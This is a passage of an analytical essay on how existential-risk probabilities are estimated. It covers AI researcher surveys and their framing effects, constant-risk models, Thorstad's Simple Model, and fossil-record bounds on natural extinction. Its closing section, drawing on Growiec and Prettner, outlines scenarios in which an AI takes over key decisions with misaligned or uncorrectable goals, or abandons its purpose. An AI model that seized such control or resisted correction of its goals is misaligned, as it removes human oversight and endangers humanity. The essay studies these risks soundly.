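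Alternatively, respondents may have paid little attention to the period. Someone who thinks of AI as a "5% sort of risk" may write 5% whether the question covers a hundred years or all time. Or people who see no deadline may supply one, perhaps their children's lifetimes, and never consider the more distant future. The group results would look much the same in all of these cases. Each participant saw only one version of the question, so nobody had a chance to notice that one period included the other.

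Asking about much shorter and much longer periods would better distinguish these explanations. If the danger is concentrated in the coming decades, answers should fall steeply when the question covers only the next five years and hardly rise when it covers a thousand. People who ignore the period would give similar answers to both questions. Comparing researchers who expect advanced AI soon with those who expect it in the 22nd century would also help, because a hundred-year deadline should affect the second group's answers far more.

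In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methodology, Katja Grace, who led all four surveys, argues that if the chance is 5% within a hundred years, it is presumably at least 5% for all time. The answers come from different people, but random assignment makes the three groups alike on average. So if all the respondents had been asked for a long-run estimate, and their estimates were coherent, the median would have been at least about 5%, apart from sampling error. This argument doesn't work when the two estimates come from separately recruited groups.

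### Which event the respondents had in mind

The AI Impacts question combines extinction with permanent disempowerment. A respondent who answers 5% may have meant 4% for extinction and 1% for disempowerment, or the reverse. AI Impacts acknowledges that the split is unclear. Some respondents mentioned outcomes other than extinction in their written comments, and Grace's impression is that AI researchers commonly worry more about those outcomes. News reports that shorten the result to "a 5% risk of extinction" may therefore overstate how likely the researchers think extinction is.

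A survey probability is weak evidence about existential catastrophe when the event it covers is much broader. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of risk from AI. For 18 of them, the experts judged the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 to be above 10%, conditional on business as usual. Either more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion would count as catastrophic, and a single hurricane can cause a loss that large.

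Even small changes to the description can make the answers logically inconsistent. Losing control of advanced AI is one way for AI advances to cause extinction or disempowerment, so its probability can't be higher than that of the general version. Yet the median for loss of control was 10%, compared with 5% for the general version, and the mean was 3.2 points higher. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference in means this large, and the 2022 survey found the same two medians.

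Unpacking is a plausible explanation, since the loss-of-control version names a specific mechanism and may bring to mind a scenario that people had overlooked. Some participants may also have read the question as asking for the chance of catastrophe *if* humans can't control advanced AI, which would make their answers higher but not incoherent. Either way, naming a mechanism changed the mean more than removing a deadline did.

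Almost all participants also answered another question about very bad outcomes. They were asked to assume that machines better and cheaper than humans at every task will exist at some point, and to divide 100% among five possible impacts "in the long run", from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean probability given to the worst outcome was 9%, and the median was 5%.

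This 9% is surprisingly low. The question has no deadline, it assumes that the dangerous technology arrives, and its worst category seems to cover at least as much as extinction or permanent disempowerment. Unless much of the danger comes from weaker AI, the answer should be no lower than the 16.2% from the general version. Grace and colleagues describe the results as close, which is true of the medians. The lower mean may reflect the format, because dividing 100% among five outcomes reminds people to leave room for the good ones. Some respondents may also have classed disempowerment as merely "on balance bad". Under either explanation, the same researchers can give noticeably different risk estimates a few minutes apart.

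### Percentages, odds and dates

Changing the answer format has had a much larger effect. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023) in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. Some of them first saw the odds of familiar unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people asked in the ordinary way. A drop of six orders of magnitude would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

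Extending the horizon could not raise an estimate by that large a factor. A person who gives 5% for the century can give at most 100% for all time, a 20-fold increase. If the 5% could as easily have been 1 in 20 million, the century estimate is a bigger source of uncertainty than everything that happens after 2100.

AI Impacts gives several reasons for doubting that the researchers' answers are so fragile. Somebody who believes the risk is one in a million but feels obliged to enter a whole percentage would naturally write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents gave answers well above 10%, and it is hard to believe that these all stand for tiny probabilities. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers than those who hadn't, although they had presumably come across other unlikely dangers while thinking about it. AI Impacts also knows of only one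 study that has found the effect.

These are good reasons not to dismiss the 5%, but they don't show that people report their real beliefs more accurately in percentages than in odds. The experiment also changed the examples and the form of the answer at the same time. The examples may have taught people what a small probability looks like, or suggested that the answer should be small.

A third type of question is about timing. When AI Impacts asks how soon AI will reach a milestone, half of the participants give the probability that it happens within 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half give the number of years until the probability reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. Both groups are estimating points on the same curve F(t), and participants are assigned at random, so the answers should agree apart from noise. In 2023, the group that gave years expected a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans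 at every task within 17 years, while the group that gave probabilities expected it within 34.

In the 2016 and 2022 surveys too, answers implied a lower probability by a given date when the question fixed the year than when it fixed the probability. Extinction surveys nearly always fix the year, asking for the chance of extinction by 2100 or within a century. If the same tendency holds for extinction, they produce lower estimates than a question such as "In what year will the cumulative risk reach 5%?" would. This is a guess, because the tendency was found for AI milestones, which are a more familiar subject than human extinction. Grace and colleagues don't know which of the two methods is more accurate.

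The gap between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations is even wider, at about 70 years in the 2023 survey. It narrowed to 56 years in the 2024 survey, with dates of 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. Grace and colleagues can't fully explain the gap. The questions are not quite equivalent, because only the one about tasks included the assumption that science continues without major disruption, and the one about occupations came after questions about particular jobs. But the gap is still a reason not to read much into the exact shape of a cumulative curve from a survey.

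### Who answers

In a self-selected group, the figures can be ten times higher. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at an event at Harvard University. Before the event, the median answer to an adapted version of the general AI Impacts question was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The audience had presumably come because the subject worried or interested them. But one can't attribute the whole difference to selection, because the adapted question included a remark about "unimpeded" AI progress and offered ranges instead of a blank to fill in, and the audience answered more than two years later.

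The same applies to interviews. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, describes a series of videos in which Palisade Research, a nonprofit, interviewed current and former employees of leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about one half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade says it found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree to be interviewed, and that safety teams are overrepresented. The interviews are evidence that some well-informed people are very worried, but they don't show how common the worry is.

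AI Impacts took more care with its sample. For the 2023 survey, it wrote to every author from the six conferences and journals whose contact details it could find, about 20,000 people. The invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" but not risk. Around 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few people quit over the questions about extinction. AI Impacts calculates that the median would still be 5% even if the people who dropped out or skipped the question were the least worried participants.

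A bigger worry is the 85% who never took part. If they would all have answered zero, the true median would be zero, and no analysis of the completed forms could rule this out. AI Impacts' best reply is indirect. If concern about AI drove people to participate, participants who had hardly thought about the subject should have given lower answers, but their median was also 5%. Only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, so a small group of activists can't have produced the result.

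Those who ignored the invitation may still differ in some other way. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected fewer extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia also took part less often than average but gave higher estimates of the risk, so the known biases partly cancel. The response rate fell to 10% for the 2024 survey, and Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because these companies now publish less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises the concern that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

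Another survey of the same profession used almost the same question but got a lower result. In 2019, researchers who had published at two of the main machine-learning conferences gave a median probability of 2% to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome of human-level AI, compared with 5% in each of the AI Impacts surveys from 2016 to 2023. The range is wider across professions. In Karger and colleagues' 2022 study, the median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 ranged from 0.38% among superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts) to 4.75% among general experts on existential risk.

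Portfolio mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. That figure measures how researchers rank their concerns, not how probable they think an existential catastrophe is. A researcher can consistently think that AI has a 10% chance of causing a permanent catastrophe and still be more worried about misinformation, which is already here.

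### Surveys among other methods

Expert surveys are among the methods that Beard, Rowe and Fox compared in their review of 67 quantified claims about existential risk. Surveys can cover anything, including events that have never happened and periods without an end. For natural catastrophes, humanity's survival record is a better source than expert opinion. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite a very low upper bound on the natural hazard rate, based on how long humans have already survived. Humanity has no comparable record of surviving advanced AI or engineered pandemics.

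Explicit models make their assumptions visible, so others can challenge them one by one, but the models don't necessarily agree. Grace and colleagues compare five models of when general human-level or transformative AI will arrive, and the median dates range from 2052 to after 3000. Forecasts based on judgement, by individual experts, forecasting groups and the website Metaculus, were mostly between 2030 and 2060. These forecasters may agree only because they read one another's work.

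Surveys also differ in how carefully they collect opinions. The study of 24 AI risks used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Participants who had to reconsider their answers might notice that their figure for loss of control exceeded their figure for all AI risk. People who fill in a form once at a conference don't get that chance. But discussion can't supply the missing evidence about the distant future, and a group may converge on a shared mistake.

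### What is left of the lower bound

An answer of 5% to the 100-year version of the AI Impacts question is a lower bound on the researcher's estimate of long-run existential risk, but not on their estimate of extinction risk, because they may have had only disempowerment in mind. The Oxford total is a lower bound on extinction risk as well, provided that participants left out outcomes such as a totalitarian world government.

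The premise that a researcher's answers are coherent is harder to defend. Suppose a researcher would answer 10% if asked about loss of control within a hundred years, and 5% if asked about any AI catastrophe at any time. These answers are inconsistent, because the second question covers a longer period and a broader event. Raising the second answer to 10% or lowering the first to 5% would fix the inconsistency equally well. Anyone who takes the century estimate as proof that the long-run risk is at least 10% is assuming that the first answer is the reliable one.

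Errors of this kind matter even more for an estimate of the risk after the deadline, because that estimate depends on the difference between two answers. The later risk of 2% that we calculated from the AI Impacts means comes from a difference of 1.8 points, but changing the description of the cause moved the mean by 3.2 points. If the general version had had a mean of 19.4%, the same calculation would have given a later risk of about 6%.

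## If risk stays the same in every century

The simplest assumption about later centuries is that each of them is as dangerous as this one. If per-century risk has the same value r every time, all the factors in the survival formula are equal. The chance of surviving n centuries is then (1 − r)ⁿ, and the cumulative risk is

F(n) = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With r = 19%, humanity's probability of surviving two centuries is 0.81 × 0.81, or about 66%, so the cumulative risk is about 34%. Each further century removes 19% of the remaining survival probability.

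For any r above zero, F(n) approaches 1 as n grows. The survival probability drops below a small number ε once n exceeds ln ε / ln(1 − r), which is finite however small r is. At 1% per century, survival becomes less likely than one in a thousand after 688 centuries. At 0.01%, it takes about 69,000. Lowering r to another positive value only delays the catastrophe, so under constant risk, the total risk over an unbounded future is zero if r is zero and 100% otherwise.

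Anyone who thinks there is some risk this century but a long-run risk below 100% therefore can't believe that the risk stays the same in every century forever. Ord is an example, since he gives humanity about a 1 in 2 chance of achieving its potential. Even if constant risk lasted only for the next billion years, it would have to be about 1 in 14 million per century for the total risk to be 50%.

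The table applies the formula to the Oxford median, Ord's estimate and a much lower rate:

| Per-century risk | F after 1 century | F after 10 | F after 100 | Half-life (centuries) | Expected further centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | 19% | 87.8% | over 99.999% | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| 1 in 6 | 16.7% | 83.8% | over 99.999% | 3.8 | 5 |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 69 | 99 |

The half-life is the time until the survival probability reaches one half. The last column is the average number of further centuries that humanity completes. To find it, one adds the chance of completing at least one century, the chance of completing at least two, and so on:

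(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r)/r

This average is longer than the half-life because a small chance of lasting a very long time pulls it up. It also stays the same however long humanity has already survived. At a 19% risk per century, humanity can expect 4.3 more centuries, even after surviving ten. Because the model treats r as known, surviving those ten centuries is only good luck. Someone unsure about r would take it as evidence that r is low.

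Small differences in r have little effect on the ten-century risk, but large ones change it greatly. The Oxford figure covers about 91.5 years. Converting it to a full century gives a rate of 20.6%, which raises the ten-century risk only from 88% to 90%. But Ord says his estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction. At the low end of that range, 1 in 18 per century, the ten-century risk is 44%, and at the high end, 1 in 2, it is 99.9%.

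### Converting between periods

Under constant risk, a probability for one period fixes the probability for every other. If the risk over a years is F(a), the risk over b years is

F(b) = 1 − (1 − F(a))^(b/a)

When the probabilities are small, this is close to multiplying or dividing in proportion.

The extinction risk of 0.1% per year, or 9.5% per century, comes from a discounting calculation in the Stern Review. The review rejected the idea that well-being matters less merely because it comes later, but it did discount future well-being because future people might never exist. At a risk of 0.1% per year, well-being a century from now gets a weight of 90.5%, the probability that people will still exist then.

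In a comment on *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?*, Simon Beard, who wrote the review of methods for quantifying existential risk with Rowe and Fox, says he thinks Stern wanted the highest discount rate he could justify ethically, and 0.1% was about the largest extinction risk he could propose without seeming alarmist. Beard compares that risk with Britain's death rate of around 0.8% per year. If both numbers were right, human extinction would account for more than a tenth of a British person's risk of dying in the near future.

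News outlets have since reported the figure as an estimate of the actual risk. Fortune (2016) presented 0.1% as the Stern Review's estimate of the annual risk, converted it to 9.5% per century, and told readers that they were more likely to die in an extinction event than in a car crash. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, wrote that scientists had suggested a risk of 0.1% per year, and perhaps as much as 0.2%. Fortune's conversion is correct, but the 0.1% is a discounting assumption, so it isn't evidence of how large the risk is.

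According to another comment on the forum post, a fixed risk of 0.1% per year gives civilization less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of lasting another 10,000 years, although agriculture is already about that old. Stern needed a rate like this because without discounting, the benefits of an endless future can be infinite, which would make his calculation useless, but he didn't need to believe that the rate would stay the same for 10,000 years.

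**John Leslie's five centuries.** Converting a 30% risk over five centuries into a constant rate gives

r = 1 − 0.7^(1/5) ≈ 6.9% per century

Dividing 30% by five gives 6% per century, which is a little too low. A 2021 copy of Wikipedia's *Global catastrophic risk* article gives around 9%, which is too high because it would mean a total risk of about 38% over five centuries.

The 30% figure is less definite than it looks. In *Apocalypse sooner or later* (Times Higher Education, 1996), the engineer Ronald Bracewell reviewed Leslie's book and quoted him as putting the chance of avoiding extinction for five centuries at "perhaps as high as 70 per cent". Read literally, this makes 30% the low end of Leslie's estimate of the risk. Bostrom likewise reports, in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), that Leslie thinks the risk *exceeds* 30%.

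In *The end is nigh*, published a month before the book, Leslie (1996) gave a risk of 40% over the same period, or 9.7% per century. He had started from about 5% after considering particular dangers, and raised it because of the doomsday argument. According to this argument, if humanity had a long and populous future, people alive today would be exceptionally early, and we should be reluctant to think ourselves so exceptional. Bracewell objected to how Leslie reached his number in the book, saying that Leslie had discussed many separate dangers and then declined to combine them, although actuaries have a standard method for calculating the joint risk year by year.

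Leslie also didn't claim that the danger was spread evenly. He thought that computers were the main threat in the near future, and that self-replicating nanotechnology capable of destroying life was probably two or three centuries away. The 6.9% makes it easier to compare his 30% with other people's century estimates, but it isn't his forecast for the 21st century and can't be used to infer what he expected after the first five centuries.

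**An old survey.** Under constant risk, the Oxford median of 19% falls to about 15.5% by October 2026, because fewer years remain before the deadline. The same correction works for any survey with a fixed deadline. If it gave a probability F for a period of D years, and a years have passed safely, the probability for the rest of the period is

1 − (1 − F)^((D − a)/D)

For the Oxford survey, D is about 91.5 years. The risk remaining before the deadline will be 10.9% at the start of 2050 and 2.3% at the start of 2090, even though the annual risk stays the same.

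The correction assumes constant risk. Without that assumption, the updated probability is (F(D) − F(a))/(1 − F(a)), which depends on how much of the danger the respondents expected in the years that have now passed. It can be anywhere from zero, if they expected all of it before October 2026, to 19%, if they expected none of it by then. Since Sandberg and Bostrom didn't ask about intermediate dates, 15.5% is a reasonable middle value for comparing their survey with a new one, but the 2008 participants might give a different figure today.

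### The Simple Model

Constant risk has had its largest influence in the debate about how much good it would do to prevent a catastrophe. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, starts from what he calls the Simple Model, which Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski devised. It assumes that every century of human existence has the same value v, that every century has the same risk r, and that every existential catastrophe is an extinction, so that nothing of value follows it. The expected value of the future is then v multiplied by the expected number of further centuries:

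V = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that people can reduce the risk in this century by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without affecting later risk. This raises the chance of surviving the century by fr. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything that follows, which adds up to v/r. The gain is

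fr × v/r = fv

The r cancels out, so halving this century's risk gains half a century's worth of value whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. The first reduction is ten percentage points, but the future if humanity survives is worth only five centuries. The second is one percentage point, and that future is worth fifty centuries.

So however dangerous the century is, making it perfectly safe gains at most v. Under constant risk, the long-run risk is 100% with or without the intervention, which only postpones humanity's end. Many people find this surprising because they imagine that averting a catastrophe now secures humanity's whole future.

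Even cutting the risk in every century from 20% to 2% only raises the expected number of further centuries from 4 to 49, and catastrophe remains certain in the end. Thorstad also considers futures in which later centuries are worth more. If the value of a century grows with the square of its number, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5v when r is 20%, compared with 0.1v in the original model. He concludes that people who think current risk is high can't justify an astronomical value for reducing it unless they also think risk will soon fall to a very low level, a view called the time of perils hypothesis.

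### Two kinds of reduction

People in these debates often use "risk" for both r and F, which can make a huge change look tiny. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) takes an example from Bostrom's 2013 paper. Bostrom supposed that a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, which comes to 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. He argued that lowering existential risk by one-millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then be worth at least a hundred million lives.

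Multiplying 10¹⁶ by 10⁻⁸ does give a hundred million. But Thorstad points out that the multiplication makes sense only if the 10⁻⁸ is a reduction in *cumulative* risk over the whole billion years. If per-century risk is constant, it has to be extremely low for humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long:

(1 − r)^10,000,000 = 10⁻⁸, so r ≈ 1.8 in a million

Thorstad gives the result as 1.6 in a million. His formula yields 1.8, but the difference doesn't affect his argument. For someone who puts the risk at 20% per century, achieving Bostrom's apparently tiny reduction would require the risk to fall about 100,000-fold and stay that low for ten million centuries. People alive today may be able to reduce the risk in this century and perhaps the next few, but it is hard to see how they could control it a million centuries from now.

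Still, this is a problem for Bostrom only if later centuries are dangerous. A small cut in this century's risk raises the chance of surviving the whole period by the size of the cut multiplied by the chance of surviving all the later centuries. If the chance of surviving the later centuries is 50%, lowering this century's risk by 2 × 10⁻⁸ is enough. If it is practically zero, as it is with a constant risk of 20% per century, no reduction confined to this century would be enough. Both men could therefore agree on this century's risk and the arithmetic, and still disagree about whether the required reduction is small.

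### "This century" is not "every century"

In his 2023 paper, Thorstad defines r as a risk that is the same in each century, and cites Ord, Rees and the Oxford survey for the view that r is very high. Readers have rightly objected that these estimates are only for this century. In the Oxford survey, Sandberg and Bostrom asked only about the period before 2100. Ord gives humanity about an even chance of fulfilling its potential, but if his 1 in 6 risk for this century held in every century, humanity would have less than an even chance of lasting four centuries.

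In 2022, Thorstad avoided the problem by defining pessimism as the belief that risk is high this century and listing constant risk as a separate assumption. In response to the objection, he has agreed that his later wording, about per-century risk, is somewhat misleading, and that many people who are pessimistic about the present expect risk to fall. His main argument still holds, because it concerns what pessimists would have to accept if they believed in constant risk, though the surveys don't show that any of them do.

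He has also suggested that a constant rate can stand for a rough average across centuries, provided the risk doesn't vary too much. This supports the formula more than it supports the numbers people put into it. Suppose the risk is 19% in the first century and 1% in each of the next nine. The average is 2.8%, and a constant 2.8% gives a ten-century risk of 24.7%, close to the true 26.0%. A constant rate of about 3.0% would match it. Using the first century's 19% as the constant rate gives 88%.

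For any fixed period, some constant rate reproduces the cumulative risk, but calculating that rate requires an estimate of the risk over the whole period, and a century estimate doesn't provide one.

An average also leaves out when the risk occurs. In the example, humanity completes an expected 7.7 of the ten centuries, while a constant risk of 2.8% per century gives 8.6. The cumulative risks are nearly equal, but risk that comes early cuts off more of the future. Thorstad likewise objects to using averages when most of the risk comes early, because they make the future look more valuable than it is.

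### Natural hazards

The assumption of constant risk is much easier to defend for asteroids and volcanoes. Human inventions have little effect on how often they threaten humanity, and nothing suggests that the next few centuries will differ from the last few thousand centuries. The fossil record supports the assumption more broadly. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) cites studies of many groups of organisms in which a constant extinction rate fits that record well.

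If the natural extinction rate is constant, humanity's age limits how high it can be. Ord makes this argument in AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020). Humans have survived for about 2,000 centuries, which would be very unlikely if each had carried a 1% risk of natural extinction. The formula puts the chance of surviving that long at 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 540 million.

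Snyder-Beattie and colleagues turn this into an upper bound. With a constant annual rate μ, the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt). They take t = 200,000, roughly the age of the oldest anatomically modern human fossils from Ethiopia, and ask which rates would make such a long survival very improbable. Setting e^(−μt) equal to one in a million gives

μ = ln(1,000,000)/200,000 ≈ 0.000069 per year

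or a little less than 1 in 14,000. They treat any higher rate as almost certainly ruled out. If they rule out only rates that would have given humanity less than a 1 in 10 chance of lasting this long, the bound is tighter, at 1 in 87,000 per year, but less secure. Older starting points lower both bounds:

| Starting point | Years survived | Bound at 1 in 10 | Bound at 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
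| Modern human fossils, Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern human fossil, Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The 1 in 10 is the chance of surviving the observed period if the rate were exactly at the bound, not the chance that the true rate is above the bound. To get a probability for the rate itself, one would also have to say how plausible different rates were before looking at the record.

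This method could underestimate the risk, because any species that studies its own past will find that it has survived. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could distort the bounds. In their simplest model, the ability to make scientific observations arises by chance, at a constant rate. Even if that rate is extremely low, the 1 in 14,000 bound loosens only by a factor of about 1.2, and the 1 in 87,000 bound by less than 2. This is because when extinction is likely, the few species that produce scientists tend to do so early, so they would look back on a shorter past than humans do.

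The distortion can be so severe that we could infer almost nothing about the extinction rate from humanity's survival record. This would happen if intelligent observers need nearly 200,000 years to develop and almost never appear sooner. The authors consider this implausible, partly because signs of modern behaviour, such as artwork and advanced tools, appear in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. If the timing varied by more than 100,000 years between human populations, it seems possible that science could have started much earlier.

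Other evidence supports the same conclusion. The highest of the typical mammal extinction rates they cite is about 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, far below both bounds. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. By one estimate, very large volcanic eruptions happen about every 17,000 years, more often than 1 in 87,000 per year, but they needn't cause extinction. Humans survived the most severe eruption of the past two million years, about 74,000 years ago.

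Over a century, the bounds correspond to natural risks of at most about 0.7% and 0.1%. Over a million years, however, a rate of 1 in 87,000 per year would give a risk of more than 99.99%, so even the tighter bound hardly restricts the long-run natural risk. The true rate may be much lower.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues show that the method doesn't strictly require a constant rate in the past. If the rate varied, the calculation gives an upper limit on its average over the whole period. But the result applies to the future only if today's rate is no higher than that past average. Air travel, for example, could now spread a natural disease to people it would never have reached before. The researchers calculate that modern conditions would need to have multiplied the natural risk by at least 14 for such a disease to have more than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing extinction.

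Humanity has no long record of living with nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or advanced AI. If we apply the same 1 in 10 test to the 81 years since 1945, it rules out only annual extinction rates above about 2.8%, or 94% per century. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues roughly illustrate how high such risks might be, using President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis was between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the lower of these odds implies an extinction risk of about 1 in 3,000 that year, more than four times their most cautious bound on the natural rate. They admit that such estimates are far more speculative than the natural bound.

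If the bound of 1 in 14,000 is right, natural hazards account for less than one of the 19 percentage points in the Oxford estimate, and the rest must come from human activity. Neither the fossil record nor the survey gives any reason to think that the risk from human activity will be the same in every century.

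## If risk rises or falls over time

Under constant risk, catastrophe is certain in the end, however low the rate. If the risk changes, humanity may have a positive chance of surviving indefinitely, but only if the per-century risks meet two conditions:

1. Their sum, r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …, is finite.
2. None of them equals 1.

The second condition is necessary because a single century of certain catastrophe puts a zero into the survival formula. The first follows from the fact that 1 − r is never larger than e^(−r). Multiplying over n centuries gives

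S(n) ≤ e^(−(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ))

If the sum grows without limit, the right-hand side falls to zero, and so does the probability of survival.

Now suppose the sum is finite. Then from some century onward, the remaining risks add up to less than one half. The chance of catastrophe in those centuries can't exceed the sum of their risks, so if humanity gets that far, it has a better than even chance of surviving forever. Its chance of getting that far is above zero, because it is the product of a finite number of survival chances that are each above zero.

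For a risk that varies continuously, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the equivalent condition that the area under the hazard curve must be finite. Roughly, the world must be on track to become ever safer. Temporary increases don't matter, but a risk that approaches zero too slowly still fails the condition. Bostrom makes the same point about a civilization that repeatedly collapses and recovers. If each cycle has some chance of being the last, the pattern is certain to end eventually unless that chance shrinks to zero fast enough.

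### Three futures that start at 19%

Suppose the risk is 19% in this century and halves in every later one, to 9.5%, 4.75% and so on. The risks add up to 38%, but multiplying the survival probabilities gives a long-run risk of about 33%. More than half of that risk falls in this century.

In the second future, the risk in century n is 19%/n, which gives 19%, then 9.5%, then 6.3%. The first two centuries are the same as in the halving future, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit, so catastrophe is eventually certain. It may take a very long time, because each doubling of the horizon reduces the probability of survival by only about 12%. The cumulative risk is about 77% after 1,000 centuries, and the probability of survival stays above 1% for some 16 billion centuries. If the risk fell as 19%/n² instead, the sum would be finite and the long-run risk would be about 28%.

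In the third future, the risk stays at 19% for three centuries and then drops to a tiny constant value. The cumulative risk after the dangerous period is 1 − 0.81³, or about 47%. What happens after that depends on how tiny the later risk is:

| Future | After 10 centuries | After 1,000 | After 1 million | No time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves each century | 33.4% | 33.4% | 33.4% | 33.4% |
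| 19%/n | 44.4% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 100% |
| Three centuries at 19%, then 1 in 10,000 | 46.9% | 51.9% | over 99.99% | 100% |
| Three centuries at 19%, then 1 in 1 million | 46.9% | 46.9% | 80.4% | 100% |
| Three centuries at 19%, then zero | 46.9% | 46.9% | 46.9% | 46.9% |

The last three rows are practically the same for the first ten centuries, so someone who expects three dangerous centuries followed by safety hasn't yet given a long-run estimate. They also have to say whether "safety" means a low constant risk or one that keeps falling, and if it is constant, how long a future they have in mind.

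### Risks of a state and risks of a transition

Whether a danger continues into later centuries depends partly on whether it is a state risk or a transition risk. A state risk lasts as long as the condition that creates it. Asteroids are a threat for as long as humanity lives on one planet and cannot deflect them, and a nuclear standoff is dangerous for as long as it continues. A transition risk comes from a change, such as the first use of a powerful new technology, and ends when the change is complete. Bostrom draws this distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Ord also uses it in discussing existential risk.

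If a state risk doesn't change, it makes sense to apply this century's figure to each later century. A standoff that lasts ten centuries with a 10% risk per century has a cumulative risk of about 65%.

Treating a transition risk as a constant rate per century counts the same event many times. Ord's 10% for AI is the product of a 50% chance that the transition to superhuman AI happens within a century and a 20% chance that humanity then loses control. Suppose that the transition is certain to happen eventually and that the 20% doesn't depend on when. The long-run risk from the transition is then 20%, however long the transition takes. Treating the original 10% as a rate per century would again give 65% after ten centuries.

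The two kinds of risk can be linked. Discovering how to engineer a pathogen is a single event, but afterwards some people know how to do it, and that is a lasting condition. An endless series of risky inventions would also behave much like a state risk, even though each invention happens only once.

The distinction matters for whether slower technological progress would make humanity safer. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model of state risk, stopping progress fixes the hazard rate at its current level and makes catastrophe certain. They argue that even if humanity returned to the world of 1924, it would largely repeat the nuclear standoffs and biological hazards of the past century. If all of the risk instead comes from developing new technology, stopping is safest, and moving faster through the same inventions may not change the total risk. In the economist Charles Jones's "Russian roulette"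 model, for example, each step carries a fixed risk however quickly it follows the last.

### Three reasons to expect a time of perils

The time of perils hypothesis is that risk will soon fall to a very low level. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined that many civilizations discover dangerous technologies, and that some learn to control them while others perish.

Thorstad sets demanding conditions for the hypothesis because he wants to know whether it can make reducing today's risk enormously valuable. He assumes a 20% risk per century during the dangerous period and calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth. If the period lasts two centuries and the later risk is 1 in 10,000 per century, the cut is worth about 160 centuries of human existence at today's value. If the period lasts 20 centuries instead, the cut is worth only 3 centuries. If the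 period lasts two centuries but the later risk is 1% per century, it is worth 1.6 centuries.

The length of the period is just as important for long-run risk. At 19% per century, the cumulative risk rises from 34% after two centuries to 88% after ten. If someone expects that rate to last three thousand years, an argument that humanity will be safe afterwards offers them little comfort, since humanity would have only about a 1 in 550 chance of surviving that long.

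Bostrom gives three reasons why the next few centuries might be a critical phase. The first is superintelligence, meaning machines far more capable than humans at practically all intellectual work. Creating it would be very dangerous, but a civilization that survived its creation and the immediate aftermath would have superintelligent foresight and planning. Thorstad doesn't try to refute this argument, because he says that doing so would raise conceptual and empirical questions about AI that don't fit in one paper. His scepticism about the time of perils therefore has a large gap, especially for readers who think that most of the current danger comes from AI.

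Two economists have described how the guidance could fail later. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider AI that can do all economically valuable work better than humans and takes over the most important decisions. If its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start, humanity may die out quickly. Even an AI that starts with good goals may be unable to correct them when circumstances change or when harmful side effects come to light. Humanity's chance of long-term survival after the takeover is then

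(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)

where p₃ is the probability that the goals are wrong at the start, and p₄ is the probability that an AI with good initial goals can't correct them later. If both are 10%, long-run risk is 19%, and nearly half of it comes after the takeover seems to have gone well. A superintelligent guardian would also have to keep working. Growiec and Prettner describe a case in which humans depend on machines that they no longer understand, and the AI then shuts itself off or stops pursuing its purpose.

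These failures show that surviving the transition may not be enough, but they don't show that risk must stay high. If the AI has good goals and can correct them, the risk from AI is zero from then on in their model. Any constant risk from other sources would still make extinction certain eventually.

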